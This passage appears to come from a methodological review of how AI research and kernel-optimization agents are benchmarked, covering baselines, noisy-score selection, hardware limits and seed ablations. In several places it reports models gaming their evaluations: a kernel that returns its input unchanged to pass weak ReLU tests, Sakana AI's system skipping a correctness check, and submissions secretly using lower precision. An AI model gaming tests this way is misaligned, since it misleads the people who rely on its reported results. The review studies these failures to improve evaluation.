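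More recent systems do better. In *JANUS*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave each system five hours per task on MLS-Bench-Lite, a 30-task subset. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 44.8 and beat every human baseline on 53% of the tasks. JANUS, which adds a component that predicts which experiments are worth running, raised these figures to 49.8 and 63%. The human average of 42.6 covers all 140 tasks, so it is not the right comparison for the subset. The percentages are more informative than the averages because whether an agent beat the best method it was given doesn't depend on how the scores are scaled.

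### FML-bench and AI4AI-Bench

Zou and colleagues chose 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and robustness. In each task, the agent starts with a recognized baseline in a public codebase and can run the validation tests up to 100 times. All six agents in the main comparison used the same model, GPT-5.4. Their average gains were between 0.132 and 0.193 of the metric's range. The AI Scientist v2, which explores a tree of possible experiments, gained the most at 0.193, followed by autoresearch, Karpathy's simple loop, at 0.192. A seventh agent, which Zou and colleagues built, gained 0.208.

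Dividing by the full range makes a gain look small when the baseline is already good. An agent that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% scores 0.05, although it removed half of the remaining errors. Dividing by the full range also gives most of the weight to tasks where the baseline is poor. On a task that involved making a model forget part of its training data, The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.944, which accounts for 27% of its total over 18 tasks. On an image-recognition task, all six agents scored between 0.005 and 0.014, so even a large relative difference between them would barely affect the averages.

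Zou and colleagues therefore also report how often each agent beat the others, which does not depend on the scale. The AI Scientist v2 won 58.5% of these comparisons and autoresearch 57.4%, so the scale does not explain the near-tie at the top. But win rates only compare the agents with one another, and would be the same if none of them had improved the baseline by much.

Chi and colleagues took the most care over the baseline. They ran each repository's unmodified code on the same hardware as the agents' submissions, with the same twelve-hour limit and evaluator, so that only the source code differed. They did this instead of using a published number, which might come from different hardware or a different test. But a program may finish before the limit, and an agent can then gain by making it train for longer, which takes no new idea. Of the 263 submissions whose changes could be classified,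 253 changed how long the program trains or how often it saves its progress.

In results from August 2026, the 29 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort averaged 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, averaged 0.250 across its effort levels. The shipped algorithm scores 0.1, so a score of 0.250 on a single task would mean the agent had covered a sixth of the distance from that algorithm to the best possible value. Some of that distance is impossible to cover. For example, no model can reach a perplexity of 1 on ordinary text, because that would require predicting every word with certainty. A low score on such a task therefore does not show that a better researcher could have done much more.

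The averages also depend heavily on one task, in which the agent improves the training of a model that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The algorithm supplied with the task solved 17% of the test puzzles, and five of the 29 combinations solved all of them. The best combination, Opus 5 at medium effort, averages 0.288 with this task and 0.209 without it.

Failures have little effect on these averages because everything worse than the shipped algorithm scores between 0 and 0.1. A submission that destroys the model loses 0.1, and another that closes 11% of the distance to the optimum makes up for it. It therefore helps to read the mean alongside the number of failures. Of 290 attempts, 124 finished below the shipped algorithm, although each agent could have matched it by changing nothing. Some of these were close to ties. On the task of fine-tuning a small coding model, 14 of the 29 submissions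 finished within 0.002 of the baseline's score of 0.127, a difference that could easily be chance.

### A search that keeps its seed cannot lose

When AlphaEvolve started from Sutherland's code, its result could not score worse than that code on the test cases used during the search. The same is true of any search that keeps its seed, including autoresearch, because the search returns the seed if every edit fails. It would therefore be true that an agent "matched or exceeded the baseline on all 20 tasks" even if it produced only broken code.

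The same guarantee distorts averages. Gains on the search cases are never negative, so one lucky success in twenty tasks makes the average gain positive. An evaluator should report how many tasks improved and by how much, and should count ties as failures to improve.

The guarantee does not cover cases left out of the search. Lyu and colleagues tested this with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. They gave it scores from two of a task's three settings and withheld the third. Scores in the visible settings held steady or rose, while performance in the hidden setting fell. The same happened when they used the visible scores to train the model itself. They tested only a few tasks, but the results show that a search can make a program worse on hidden cases while its recorded scores improve.

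### The best of many noisy scores

Two training runs of identical code usually give slightly different results, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, and timings vary too. A search that tries many edits and keeps the one with the best score will therefore favor lucky edits.

Suppose an agent makes 100 edits that have no effect, such as renaming variables, and their scores vary independently and normally around the same true value. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. If the standard deviation is 0.4 accuracy points, the highest-scoring edit will appear to have gained about one point. This apparent gain grows slowly with the number of edits, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 edits to 3.2 for 1,000.

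Such a search can look like it is making progress. If the agent keeps an edit whenever it beats the best score so far, it will keep about four of the 100 useless edits, and a plot of the best score over time will rise in steps. With 700 useless edits, it would keep about six on average. Karpathy's agent found 20 changes in 700 experiments, more than luck alone would be likely to produce, and together they also sped up the training of a larger model. The speedup on the larger model is much better evidence than the number of changes, because a lucky score on the small model would not carry over.

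The remedy is to choose the winner first and then score it again on held-out cases. The new score still has random error, but that error did not affect which program won. If the 100 edits did nothing, the winner's expected gain is zero. The evaluator should also rescore the seed in the same way and look only at the winner's held-out score, because choosing the best of 100 held-out scores would bring the bias back.

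FML-bench follows this procedure. The agent sees only validation scores, and the framework runs the best program once on a held-out test. The AI Scientist v2 had an average test gain of 0.193, and its validation and test gains differed by 0.025 on average. OpenEvolve had an average test gain of 0.151, with an average difference of 0.045. These are absolute differences, so they do not show how much of the validation gain was luck, but they are large enough to matter when two agents have similar scores. In the JANUS experiments, development and test scores never differed by more than one point out of 100.

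The right way to rescore a result depends on where the randomness comes from. Testing the same trained model on new questions removes luck in the choice of questions, but the model may also have come from an unusually good training run. AI4AI-Bench retrains the model from scratch, which is the only way to remove both kinds of luck. This takes up to twelve hours of GPU time per submission, so few searches could do it for every candidate, but they need it only for the winner.

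Held-out scores are less useful if the evaluator replaces negative gains with zero, as Zou and colleagues do. If an edit changes nothing, random errors above and below the baseline should cancel out over many tasks. Replacing negative results with zero leaves only the positive errors, so the useless edit shows an average gain of about 0.4 standard deviations of the error.

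## Checking how strong the baseline was

An evaluator can measure a gain correctly and still learn little about the agent, because a slow program is easy to beat. This matters most in kernel optimization, where people report results as speedups over a baseline. The same kernel can be 28 times as fast as one baseline and slower than another.

### The ladder of baselines

The baselines for a kernel form a rough ladder, from easiest to hardest to beat:

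1. **Naive loops.** A direct translation of the mathematics into code, which handles one number at a time.
2. **Compiler-optimized code.** The same loops after a compiler has rearranged them and used vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once.
3. **A general library.** Code that people optimized to run reasonably fast on many chips and input sizes. One example is ncnn, Tencent's library for running neural networks on phones.
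4. **A vendor's hand-tuned kernel.** Code from engineers who know the chip in detail, such as KleidiAI, a collection of kernels by the chip designer Arm.
5. **The hardware limit, or "speed of light".** The shortest time in which the chip could do the work, whatever the program.

Huang and colleagues measured each of these levels for their KernelShift benchmark. Their main comparison used 79 of the 99 kernels on an Arm-based server processor. The table shows their results for two groups of kernels, converted to multiples of the speed of naive loops.

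| | 23 kernels from ncnn | 6 kernels from KleidiAI |
|---|---|---|
| Naive loops | 1 | 1 |
| The same loops, best compiler settings | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| The library's own kernels | 5.3 | 40 |
| The best agent's kernels | 14 | 28 |
| Hardware limit | 77 | 93 |

KernelShift started its agents from compiler-optimized loops but scored their kernels against the library's. The best score was 2.74 on ncnn and 0.70 on KleidiAI, about a fourfold difference. Yet the best agent on the KleidiAI tasks improved more on the naive code and reached 30% of the hardware limit, compared with 19% on ncnn. Its score was lower because Arm's engineers had optimized their library much better than ncnn's engineers had.

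Six kernels are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the KleidiAI score runs from 0.45 to 0.98. The interval for ncnn runs from 2.05 to 3.68, so chance does not explain the difference. Newer hardware features may explain part of it, because the ncnn kernels use an older set of Arm vector instructions and the agents could also use a newer one.

### How to calculate the hardware limit

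A kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data to and from memory. A chip can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the limit:

shortest time = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) works through an example for a recent NVIDIA GPU. The kernel multiplies two matrices and adds a third to the result. It has to move about 126 megabytes and do about 54 billion operations, or 427 for each byte. The GPU's memory can move 8 terabytes per second, so moving the data takes at least 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds, so the kernel can't run faster than that. For an operation that does little arithmetic on each number, such as adding two lists, memory speed would set the limit instead.

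The calculation usually assumes that the chip reads each input from main memory only once, as Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*. If the data does not fit in the chip's fast internal memory, the kernel has to read some of it again, and no program can reach the calculated limit. The calculation can also underestimate how fast a kernel can run. Chips do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer digits, so a kernel that lowers the precision can beat a limit calculated for full precision.

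The number of operations also depends on the algorithm. One task in KernelBench, a widely used set of GPU problems, multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. This only scales each row, but the supplied code carries out the full multiplication. Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report in *KERNELOPT* that their agent system's code scaled the rows instead and ran 89 times as fast as the compiled original. A speed limit calculated from the original's operation count would have been far too low. The speedup is weak evidence of skill in writing kernels, since a programmer could make the same change in one line of ordinary PyTorch.

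### Scores fall as the reference gets stronger

For each of the 79 kernels, Huang and colleagues compared the agents' median score with the expert kernel's speedup over naive loops. The agents tended to score lower on kernels where the expert's speedup was larger. The Spearman correlation was −0.69, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites.

This doesn't show that the agents did worse work on those kernels, because the expert's running time enters both quantities and builds in some negative correlation. Suppose agents made every kernel exactly 10 times as fast as naive loops. They would score 5 where the expert's kernel was twice as fast as the loops, and 0.5 where it was 20 times as fast. The correlation would be −1 even though the agents did equally well on every kernel. The result is better read as a warning about the score, which depends heavily on how much work the experts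 had already done.

Two examples from llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, show how misleading the score can be. Its RMSNorm kernel rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. The expert code for this kernel is only 1.3 times as fast as naive loops, and the agents' median score was 6.0. Another group of kernels multiplies matrices stored in q4_K_M, a compressed format that uses about four bits per number. For these, the expert code was already 25 to 29 times as fast as naive loops, and the agents' median scores were between 0.57 and 0.69.

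Multiplying the two figures gives the agents' speedup over naive loops:

| | Expert over naive loops | Agents over expert | Agents over naive loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 1.3 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| q4_K_M kernels | 25 to 29 | 0.57 to 0.69 | 14 to 20 |

The agents sped up the q4_K_M kernels about twice as much as RMSNorm, yet scored only about a tenth as high. The q4_K_M work may therefore be the larger achievement, although the two operations differ in how much they can be sped up. RMSNorm does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so memory speed may make a 14-fold speedup impossible. Readers cannot check this because Huang and colleagues give hardware limits only for groups of kernels. A large speedup also isn't necessarily difficult, since the llama.cpp code is public and a model that saw the expert kernels in training could reproduce much of their design.

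A single library can supply both a weak and a strong baseline. In a separate experiment, an agent wrote matrix-multiplication kernels for llama.cpp, and Huang and colleagues timed how quickly the program read a prompt when running the model Qwen3.5-4B on one processor core. With the agent's kernels, it was 1.4 times as fast as the original llama.cpp. The original ran in its fast mode, which rearranges the model's weights in advance. With that mode off, the original ran at 0.46 of its normal speed, so the agent's kernels would have looked 3 times as fast as the baseline. The agent also had an easier job than the library's authors, because each of its kernels has to handle only one size of weight matrix.

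### KernelBench and the PyTorch baseline

Most published speedups for GPU kernels use PyTorch as the baseline. *KernelBench* (2025) did much to establish this practice. Each of its 250 problems gives the model a piece of PyTorch code, and the model has to write a faster GPU kernel with the same output. The problems are 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (Level 3).

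By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, executing each operation separately with a ready-made kernel. Its other common mode, `torch.compile`, analyzes the whole program first and can fuse several operations into one kernel, so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back. *KernelBench* reports results for both modes but focuses on eager mode, because the speed of `torch.compile` varied with its settings. Compiled code was generally faster on Levels 2 and 3 but sometimes slower on Level 1, because compiled programs have a small fixed delay each time they run.

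How strong a baseline eager PyTorch is depends on the operation. For a single matrix multiplication, it calls NVIDIA's highly tuned library, which is very hard to beat. But it runs a chain of operations with many unnecessary memory reads and writes, so a model can gain a lot of speed just by fusing the steps. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) found that trivial changes that slightly beat eager mode usually fail to beat compiled code.

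Poddar and colleagues measured how much this matters by timing their agent system against both modes:

| | `torch.compile` over eager | Agent system over `torch.compile` | Agent system over eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.22 | 1.40 | 1.72 |
| Level 2 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1.79 |
| Level 3 | 1.43 | 1.07 | 1.56 |

The system's largest gain over eager mode is on Level 2, but turning on the compiler alone gives about three quarters of that gain on a log scale. Lower precision accounts for some of the rest. If the 17 results that used or may have used lower-precision arithmetic count as no improvement, the average Level 2 speedup over compiled code falls from 1.15 to 1.07. This adjustment is probably too harsh, since some of those kernels also had other improvements. Despite these averages, the system beat compiled code by more than 3% on only 70 of the 250 problems, and its median speedup on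 Level 2 was 1.00.

### One setting that reversed the result

The baseline's precision setting can matter even more than the choice of mode. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have special circuits for multiplying matrices, called Tensor Cores. PyTorch can use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers if it rounds the inputs to a shorter format called TF32, which reduces accuracy only slightly in most neural networks. A programmer can turn this on with one line of code, but it is off in KernelBench's standard baseline.

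In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested seven models with the setting on. Each model made five independent attempts at every problem, without feedback, and its fastest correct kernel counted. On Level 2, the kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, ran at 1.67 times the speed of eager PyTorch with the setting off and 0.88 times with it on. The kernels were the same in both cases, so the one-line change made PyTorch about 1.9 times as fast on these problems.

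Zhang and colleagues also made the correctness tests harder. The standard tests use random numbers between 0 and 1, and GPT-5.5 exploited this on a problem about ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its kernel returned the input unchanged, which is correct when no number is negative, and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The new tests add negative, larger and much smaller numbers. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average over all levels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and no model averaged more than 1 on any level. The harder tests accounted for much of the drop on Level 1, where shortcuts like this are easiest, but for little of it on Level 2.

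The experiment doesn't show that these models can't write fast kernels. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63 over eager mode on Level 2. Much of this probably came from fusing operations, so the advantage over compiled code would be smaller. The models also couldn't run their code and revise it, which agents do routinely. The experiment does undermine any earlier claim of a speedup over 32-bit PyTorch made without stating whether TF32 was on.

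Baselines also change over time. *FastKernels* (2026) compares agents with software that companies use in production, such as vLLM for running language models, and fixes the software versions for each benchmark release. In the four months before it fixed the current versions, the speed of its reference code for the median model changed by 1% to 9%. A reported gain of 5% could disappear after a library update. An evaluator should record the baseline's version, mode, precision and hardware, and time it again on the same machine as the agent's kernel.

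### Scoring kernels against the hardware limit

Lin and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, built SOL-ExecBench to avoid dependence on a software baseline. It has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. Each also comes with PyTorch code, but only to define the correct output. They warn that this code is written to be clear and portable, and that nobody should assume it is fast. The score is

1 / (1 + (kernel's time − limit) / (baseline's time − limit))

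A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 milliseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67.

Lin and colleagues ran a team of agents on all the problems, with the PyTorch code as the baseline. The median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the hardware limit. They found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from that limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still more than ten times slower than the hardware allowed, so a large speedup on such a problem shows mainly that PyTorch was slow.

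A weak baseline can still inflate the new score. Suppose the limit is 1 millisecond, the PyTorch baseline takes 100 and the agent's kernel takes 10. The kernel scores 0.92, close to perfect, although a kernel at the limit would be ten times as fast. Lin and colleagues plan to use the agents' best kernels as the baseline for future submissions, which would reduce the problem. With a 10-millisecond baseline, the same kernel would score 0.5.

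A simpler measure, which doesn't involve a baseline, is the limit divided by the kernel's time. In this example it is 10%. The 19% and 30% in the KernelShift results use this measure. It shows how good a kernel is but not how much the agent contributed, because a kernel the agent copied from an expert would get the same figure. To judge the agent's share, a reader also needs the percentage for the starting code. For the KleidiAI tasks it was 1.5%, so almost all of the final speed came from changes the agent made.

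Hari and colleagues compared the speed of kernels for 59 KernelBench problems with the limits set by the hardware. For each problem, they took the fastest valid kernel from all their experiments, which used three models and several versions of their agent. On average, these kernels ran 3.91 times as fast as PyTorch, while the limit was 7.46 times, so they reached about half of the theoretical speed. However, that limit assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and a kernel that kept to 32 bits could not have reached it.

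### Speedups that were measurement errors

A hardware limit also helps catch false results, because a kernel that beats it has probably skipped some of the work. Hari and colleagues flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the limit. This caught few cases, because most cheating kernels were too slow to beat the limit. They also had a language model review the code and removed kernels that only called existing PyTorch operations. Without these checks, one system's average speedup would have been 5.34 instead of 2.85. In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions for cheating, most often for secretly computing at lower precision.

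In the best-known case, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025 the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The company reported a median speedup of 1.34 over PyTorch on KernelBench's 250 problems, and speedups of up to 381 on individual operations. Outside researchers could not confirm the results. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Hari and colleagues later reviewed the kernels Sakana AI had published for their 59 problems and found an acceptable kernel for 52 of them, with an average speedup of 1.13 by Sakana AI's own timings. The two speedup figures cover different problems, so the gap between them does not measure the size of the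 error. But the review suggests that the system did produce some real but modest improvements.

### Where AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention result belongs

AlphaEvolve's speedup of up to 32.5% on FlashAttention is smaller than these figures, but its baseline was much stronger than naive code. FlashAttention is an expert-designed method for computing attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. Zhang and colleagues put its speed at 2 to 4 times that of standard attention. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve edited low-level GPU instructions, which compilers have usually already optimized heavily. The baseline was therefore an expert's algorithm that a compiler had already optimized, making it stronger than ordinary compiled code but probably weaker than a version a vendor had tuned by hand for that chip.

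If Google's version had the usual advantage over standard attention, AlphaEvolve's kernel would be about 2.7 to 5.3 times as fast as standard attention. The announcement instead uses the more careful comparison, a speedup of "up to" 32.5% over Google's version. But that is the best case, and the announcement gives neither the distance from the hardware limit nor a comparison with a hand-tuned kernel. It also says engineers don't normally edit this kind of code directly, so some of the improvement may have been available simply because nobody had looked for it there.

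## Running the same agent with and without the seed

An evaluator can test whether the agent could have written its program without the seed by running an ablation, which removes one component, in this case the seed, and keeps the rest fixed. Comparing the program with a strong baseline only shows how good the program is.

### How to set up the comparison

The comparison needs four arms, or experimental conditions:

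1. The evaluator scores the seed untouched.
2. The model writes programs from the task description without seeing any scores, and the evaluator keeps the best one. This is prompting alone.
3. The agent runs its full search loop but has to write its own first programs. This is search from scratch.
4. The agent runs the same loop with the seed in its starting population.

The agent's score when it searches from scratch, minus its score from prompting alone, shows how much the feedback loop adds. The change in score when the search starts from the seed instead of from scratch shows how much the seed adds. The score of the search from the seed, minus the score of the untouched seed, shows how much the agent improved on what people gave it.

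The model version, prompt, evaluator, scaffold and proposal budget must be the same in every arm that uses the agent. The prompt is easy to get wrong because a seed shows the agent what its function should be called and what data it will receive. A researcher who removes the seed has to put these details in the prompt, or the agent may fail for trivial reasons.

Each arm also needs several runs, because results vary a lot. In *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent*, Woo (2026) made six runs on each of eight tasks. Reporting only the best run on each task would have raised the average improvement from 1.81-fold to 2.46-fold. Three runs per arm are too few for a firm conclusion, because all three runs in one arm would beat all three in the other by chance one time in ten. With five runs per arm, a complete split like this would happen by chance about one time in 126.

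Held-out scoring matters here because a seed can affect how well a result generalizes. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) describes a search for rules that reword programming tasks so that language models solve more of them. When the search began with no rules, it rediscovered some of the human-written ones and improved accuracy on the training problems but not on the test problems. An evaluator who looked only at training scores might have concluded that the seed rules were unnecessary.

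### The radio-slicing experiment

Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, ran an unusually clean version of this comparison. The agent had to write a Python program that divides a mobile base station's radio capacity among the services using it. Four services, called slices, are each promised a data rate, and ordinary traffic gets whatever is left. The program allocates 100 points of capacity, at most 70 of them to the four slices. Keeping all four promises would take 80 points even with perfect signals, so the program's allocation determines which promises are broken. The signals also fade and recover at different times, and information about each change reaches the program one time step late.

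At every step, the program gains a slice's full weight if the slice gets what it was promised and loses half the weight if it doesn't. Giving a slice almost enough capacity therefore scores badly, since it uses up points and still counts as a failure. The program also gets credit for ordinary traffic and a small penalty for each allocation it changes.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote all the programs. The experiment had seven arms with ten runs each, and each run had a budget of 64 proposals. In the search arms, the model first wrote 16 programs and then made 12 rounds of four revisions, each to one of the four best programs so far. The five seeded arms received their seed in addition to the 64 proposals. Every arm used the same prompt, which the researchers had sealed in advance.

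During the search, a program's score was its worst result on 16 simulated signal traces. Afterward, the researchers scored each run's winner on 200 new traces. In the table, a gain of 0% means the program did as well as a simple rule with fixed signal thresholds, and 100% means it did as well as a policy that always has access to the true current signal. No program in the experiment had that access. The ± figures are standard deviations over the ten runs.

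| Arm | Seed's score during search | Held-out score | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | none | 0.158 ± 0.160 | 16.3% |
| Search from scratch | none | 0.327 ± 0.192 | 32.1% |
| Search from the fixed-threshold rule | −0.048 | 0.529 ± 0.219 | 51.0% |
| Search from a greedy program | 0.204 | 0.608 ± 0.081 | 58.5% |
| Search from the "prompting seed" | 0.297 | 0.436 ± 0.104 | 42.3% |
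| Search from the expert rule | 0.541 | 0.677 ± 0.045 | 64.9% |
| Search from an earlier search's champion | 0.678 | 0.712 ± 0.007 | 68.2% |
| Expert rule, untouched | 0.541 | 0.613 | 58.9% |

The expert rule is a hand-written program that checks every combination of slices within its budget and picks the one with the best predicted score. Without the rule as its seed, the agent reached 32.1%, far below the 58.9% the rule reached alone. With the seed, the agent reached 64.9%, but a reader who saw only that score would not know that people had already supplied a program almost as good.

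The agent's improvement on the expert rule is small but probably real. The ten runs averaged 0.064 above the rule, with a standard error of about 0.014. The evidence that the feedback loop helps is weaker. Search from scratch beat prompting alone by 0.169, with a standard error of about 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance, though that is unlikely.

The highest score is the least informative about the agent, because the champion came from an earlier search that the budget of 64 proposals does not include. On the search traces, the ten new runs raised the champion's score only from 0.678 to 0.681. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari do not give the untouched champion's held-out score, so readers cannot tell how much of the 68.2% the new search added. They also do not give held-out scores for the untouched greedy program or prompting seed. An evaluator should therefore score every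 seed on the held-out cases.

### Why a seed that scored zero still helped

Search that started from the fixed-threshold rule reached 51.0%. The scale sets that rule's score at zero, so subtracting the seed's score would credit the agent with all 51 points, even though the same agent reached only 32.1% from scratch.

The likely explanation is a formula in the rule that the prompt left out. It gives the data rate that one point of capacity delivers at each level of signal quality, from 0.30 megabits per second with the worst signal to 2.39 with the best. The rate follows a curve, but a program without the formula has to guess, and a natural guess is a straight line between the two extremes. Halfway up the signal scale, one point delivers about 1.0 megabits per second, while a straight line predicts 1.35. To keep a promise of 44 megabits per second at that level, a program that uses the straight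 line would assign 33 points when it needs 44, so it would break the promise and waste the 33 points.

The fixed-threshold rule scores badly because it handles each slice separately and ignores the shared limit. The agent could fix that by revising the code, and it kept the formula's benefit. So a program's score does not show how much useful knowledge its code contains.

This knowledge can make a large difference to a program's score. The researchers read the code of five of the weaker evolved programs and found an error in each. One program assumed that a point delivers 12 megabits per second with the best signal, five times the true figure. Correcting that number raised the program's score on the search traces from 0.32 to 0.73, higher than the average of any arm. The researchers made this correction by hand after the search, so it is not part of the agent's result.

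The two arms differ by 0.20 in held-out score, with a standard error of about 0.09. This does not prove that the formula caused the whole difference, because the seed also gave the agent a working program to copy from. An extra arm with the formula in the prompt and no seed would separate the formula's effect from the program's.

The results also come from one small model and one simulated task. The held-out traces follow the same cycle of fading as the search traces and differ only in their random noise, so they don't show how well the programs would perform on a different pattern.

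### A stronger model needed the seed less

Woo's study suggests that the value of a seed depends on the model. One of its problems is structure relaxation, which moves the atoms of a simulated molecule or crystal until the forces on them are nearly zero. Each force calculation can take a lot of computing time, so the score is the average number of calculations, and lower is better. Claude Opus 5 started either from one of four established methods in a widely used software library or from a bare 81-line program that always moves the atoms in the direction of the forces. It made six runs of about 500 attempts from each starting point.

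| Program | Force calculations per held-out problem |
|---|---|
| Library's L-BFGS method, untouched | 50.5 |
| Library's best method on these problems, untouched | 38.5 |
| Search from the bare program | 30.6 |
| Search from the library's BFGS method | 26.5 |

Unlike the small model in the radio experiment, Opus 5 beat the best human method without receiving it as a seed. Starting from BFGS reduced the calculations by a further 13%, but Woo warns that the study cannot reliably detect differences of less than about 10% to 15%. BFGS was also the most successful of the four library seeds, so using it for the comparison favors the seeded runs. But agents that started from a library method had to stay within its general type, while agents that started from the bare program could replace everything.

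A second problem was finding the path that atoms take during a chemical reaction. The agent's method needed 1,129 calculations when the agent started from the bare program and 903 when it started from the better library seed. The unmodified library methods needed more than 2,100, though about half of that figure is a penalty for reactions they failed to solve.

The agent still had human knowledge to draw on without the seed. Woo found that the optimizers Opus 5 wrote from the bare program mostly reassembled published methods, which it had presumably learned in training. The ablation measures the value of giving the agent a particular file, and that value is lower when the model has already learned much of what the file contains.

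The largest gains came when agents running Claude Fable 5.1 started from the bare program but could also read and copy code from all the earlier runs on the same problem. After only 100 attempts, their programs needed between 15.0 and 16.4 force calculations. Woo points out that these runs depend on the computing time spent on the earlier ones. The study also didn't test continuing the best earlier run for another 100 attempts, so we can't tell how much the agents gained from reading about the others.

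### When a better seed leads to a worse result

A lower-scoring seed can lead to a higher final score. In the radio experiment, the greedy program started at 0.204 and the prompting seed at 0.297, but search raised the greedy program to 0.564 and the prompting seed to only 0.394. The gap persisted on the held-out traces, where it was about four times its standard error, so luck in the search is an unlikely explanation.

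The greedy program has 40 lines and the prompting seed has 134. A short program may be easier for a model to understand and change without breaking it. But Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari note that the two programs also differ in structure and in the knowledge they contain, so the experiment does not show that length was the cause.

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to improve computer systems and found cases in both directions. One task, Can't-Be-Late, is to schedule a cloud job so that it finishes by a deadline at the lowest cost. The program can rent cheap machines that the provider may take back at any time, or expensive ones that are always available. A simple seed uses cheap machines until waiting longer would risk missing the deadline. A stronger published policy, Uniform Progress, compares the job's progress with a steady schedule and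 rents an expensive machine when the job falls behind.

Search from the simple seed produced better results than search from Uniform Progress. The best policy saved 6% more than Uniform Progress on average. It tracks how long cheap machines usually last, and sometimes waits instead of taking one that might soon disappear. Uniform Progress takes every cheap machine on offer, and Cheng and colleagues argue that starting from it restricted the search. They don't give the scores of the runs that started from Uniform Progress, so the size of the difference between the two starting points is unknown.

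On another task, LLM-SQL, the simple seed failed. The program has to rearrange a table before a language model processes it row by row, so that consecutive rows begin with the same text and the system can reuse earlier work. When the agent started from a program that never reordered columns, its search stalled before it found a way to use different column orders for different rows. The best published method already did that, and when the agent started from it, the agent made the program three times as fast with about the same amount of reuse.

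These results are compatible. The published LLM-SQL method contained an idea the search could not find by itself, and the remaining work was making the code faster, which agents do well. With Uniform Progress, the best new policy had to abandon an idea in the seed. That is hard for an agent that starts from a strong program and keeps only improvements, because the first version of a replacement for the central idea usually scores worse.

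One remedy is to use several different seeds. Cheng and colleagues ran LLM-SQL with separate populations of programs. The score never rose above 0.74 when every population started from the best published method, but one population reached 0.7755 when they started from programs with different designs. Diversity may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the varied seeds may also have given the agent more human ideas to work with.

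*EGG* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar approach on GPU kernels. Its system has a model write several structurally different kernels, refines each one and continues with the fastest. This raised the average speedup over PyTorch from 1.84 times to 2.13 times. In one example, the first kernel took 30 milliseconds and the second took 76. After one round of refinement, the first took 19 milliseconds, while the second took only 12 because the model had turned it into a matrix multiplication. If the system had picked the faster kernel before refining them, it would have discarded the one that ended up faster.

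A poor seed can also be worse than none. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), agents plan how to finish video games as quickly as possible. They did worse when given a recording of a slow run than when they worked out their own routes. But they could improve a recording that was already close to the best possible time.

### Kernels from specialist models

In kernel optimization, a seed's main benefit may be that it works at all. *Kernel Foundry* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared starting points on the first two levels of KernelBench, each with 100 problems. The general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 revised the seed kernels for 30 rounds per problem. The seeds came from DeepSeek-V3 itself or from one of two specialist models trained to write GPU kernels, KernelLLM and AutoTriton. The paper calls the specialist models' kernels "expert" seeds, but no person wrote them for these problems.

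The table gives the percentage of problems with a correct kernel, the number of kernels that beat PyTorch, and the average speedup, which appears to count failed kernels as zero. The figures for the untouched specialist kernels exclude cheats, most of which called PyTorch's own functions.

| | Level 1 correct | Level 1 faster | Level 1 speedup | Level 2 correct | Level 2 faster | Level 2 speedup |
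|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no search | 52% | 6 | 0.71 | 23% | 17 | 0.26 |
| KernelLLM, untouched | 19% | 3 | 0.13 | 28% | 27 | 0.39 |
| AutoTriton, untouched | 76% | 11 | 0.98 | 92% | 50 | 0.95 |
| Search without specialist seeds | 55% | 10 | 0.81 | 40% | 26 | 0.43 |
| Search from KernelLLM | 60% | 16 | 0.91 | 45% | 38 | 0.56 |
| Search from AutoTriton | 86% | 17 | 1.30 | 97% | 71 | 1.08 |
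| The same, with diagnosis | 95% | 35 | 1.39 | 98% | 86 | 1.17 |
| The same, with diagnosis and experience library | 98% | 41 | 1.47 | 99% | 90 | 2.85 |

On Level 2, search that started from AutoTriton's kernels produced correct code for 97% of problems, but those kernels were already correct for 92% before any search. Search without specialist seeds reached 40%. Almost all of the correct results therefore came from AutoTriton. The search contributed more to speed, raising the number of kernels that beat PyTorch from 50 to 71.

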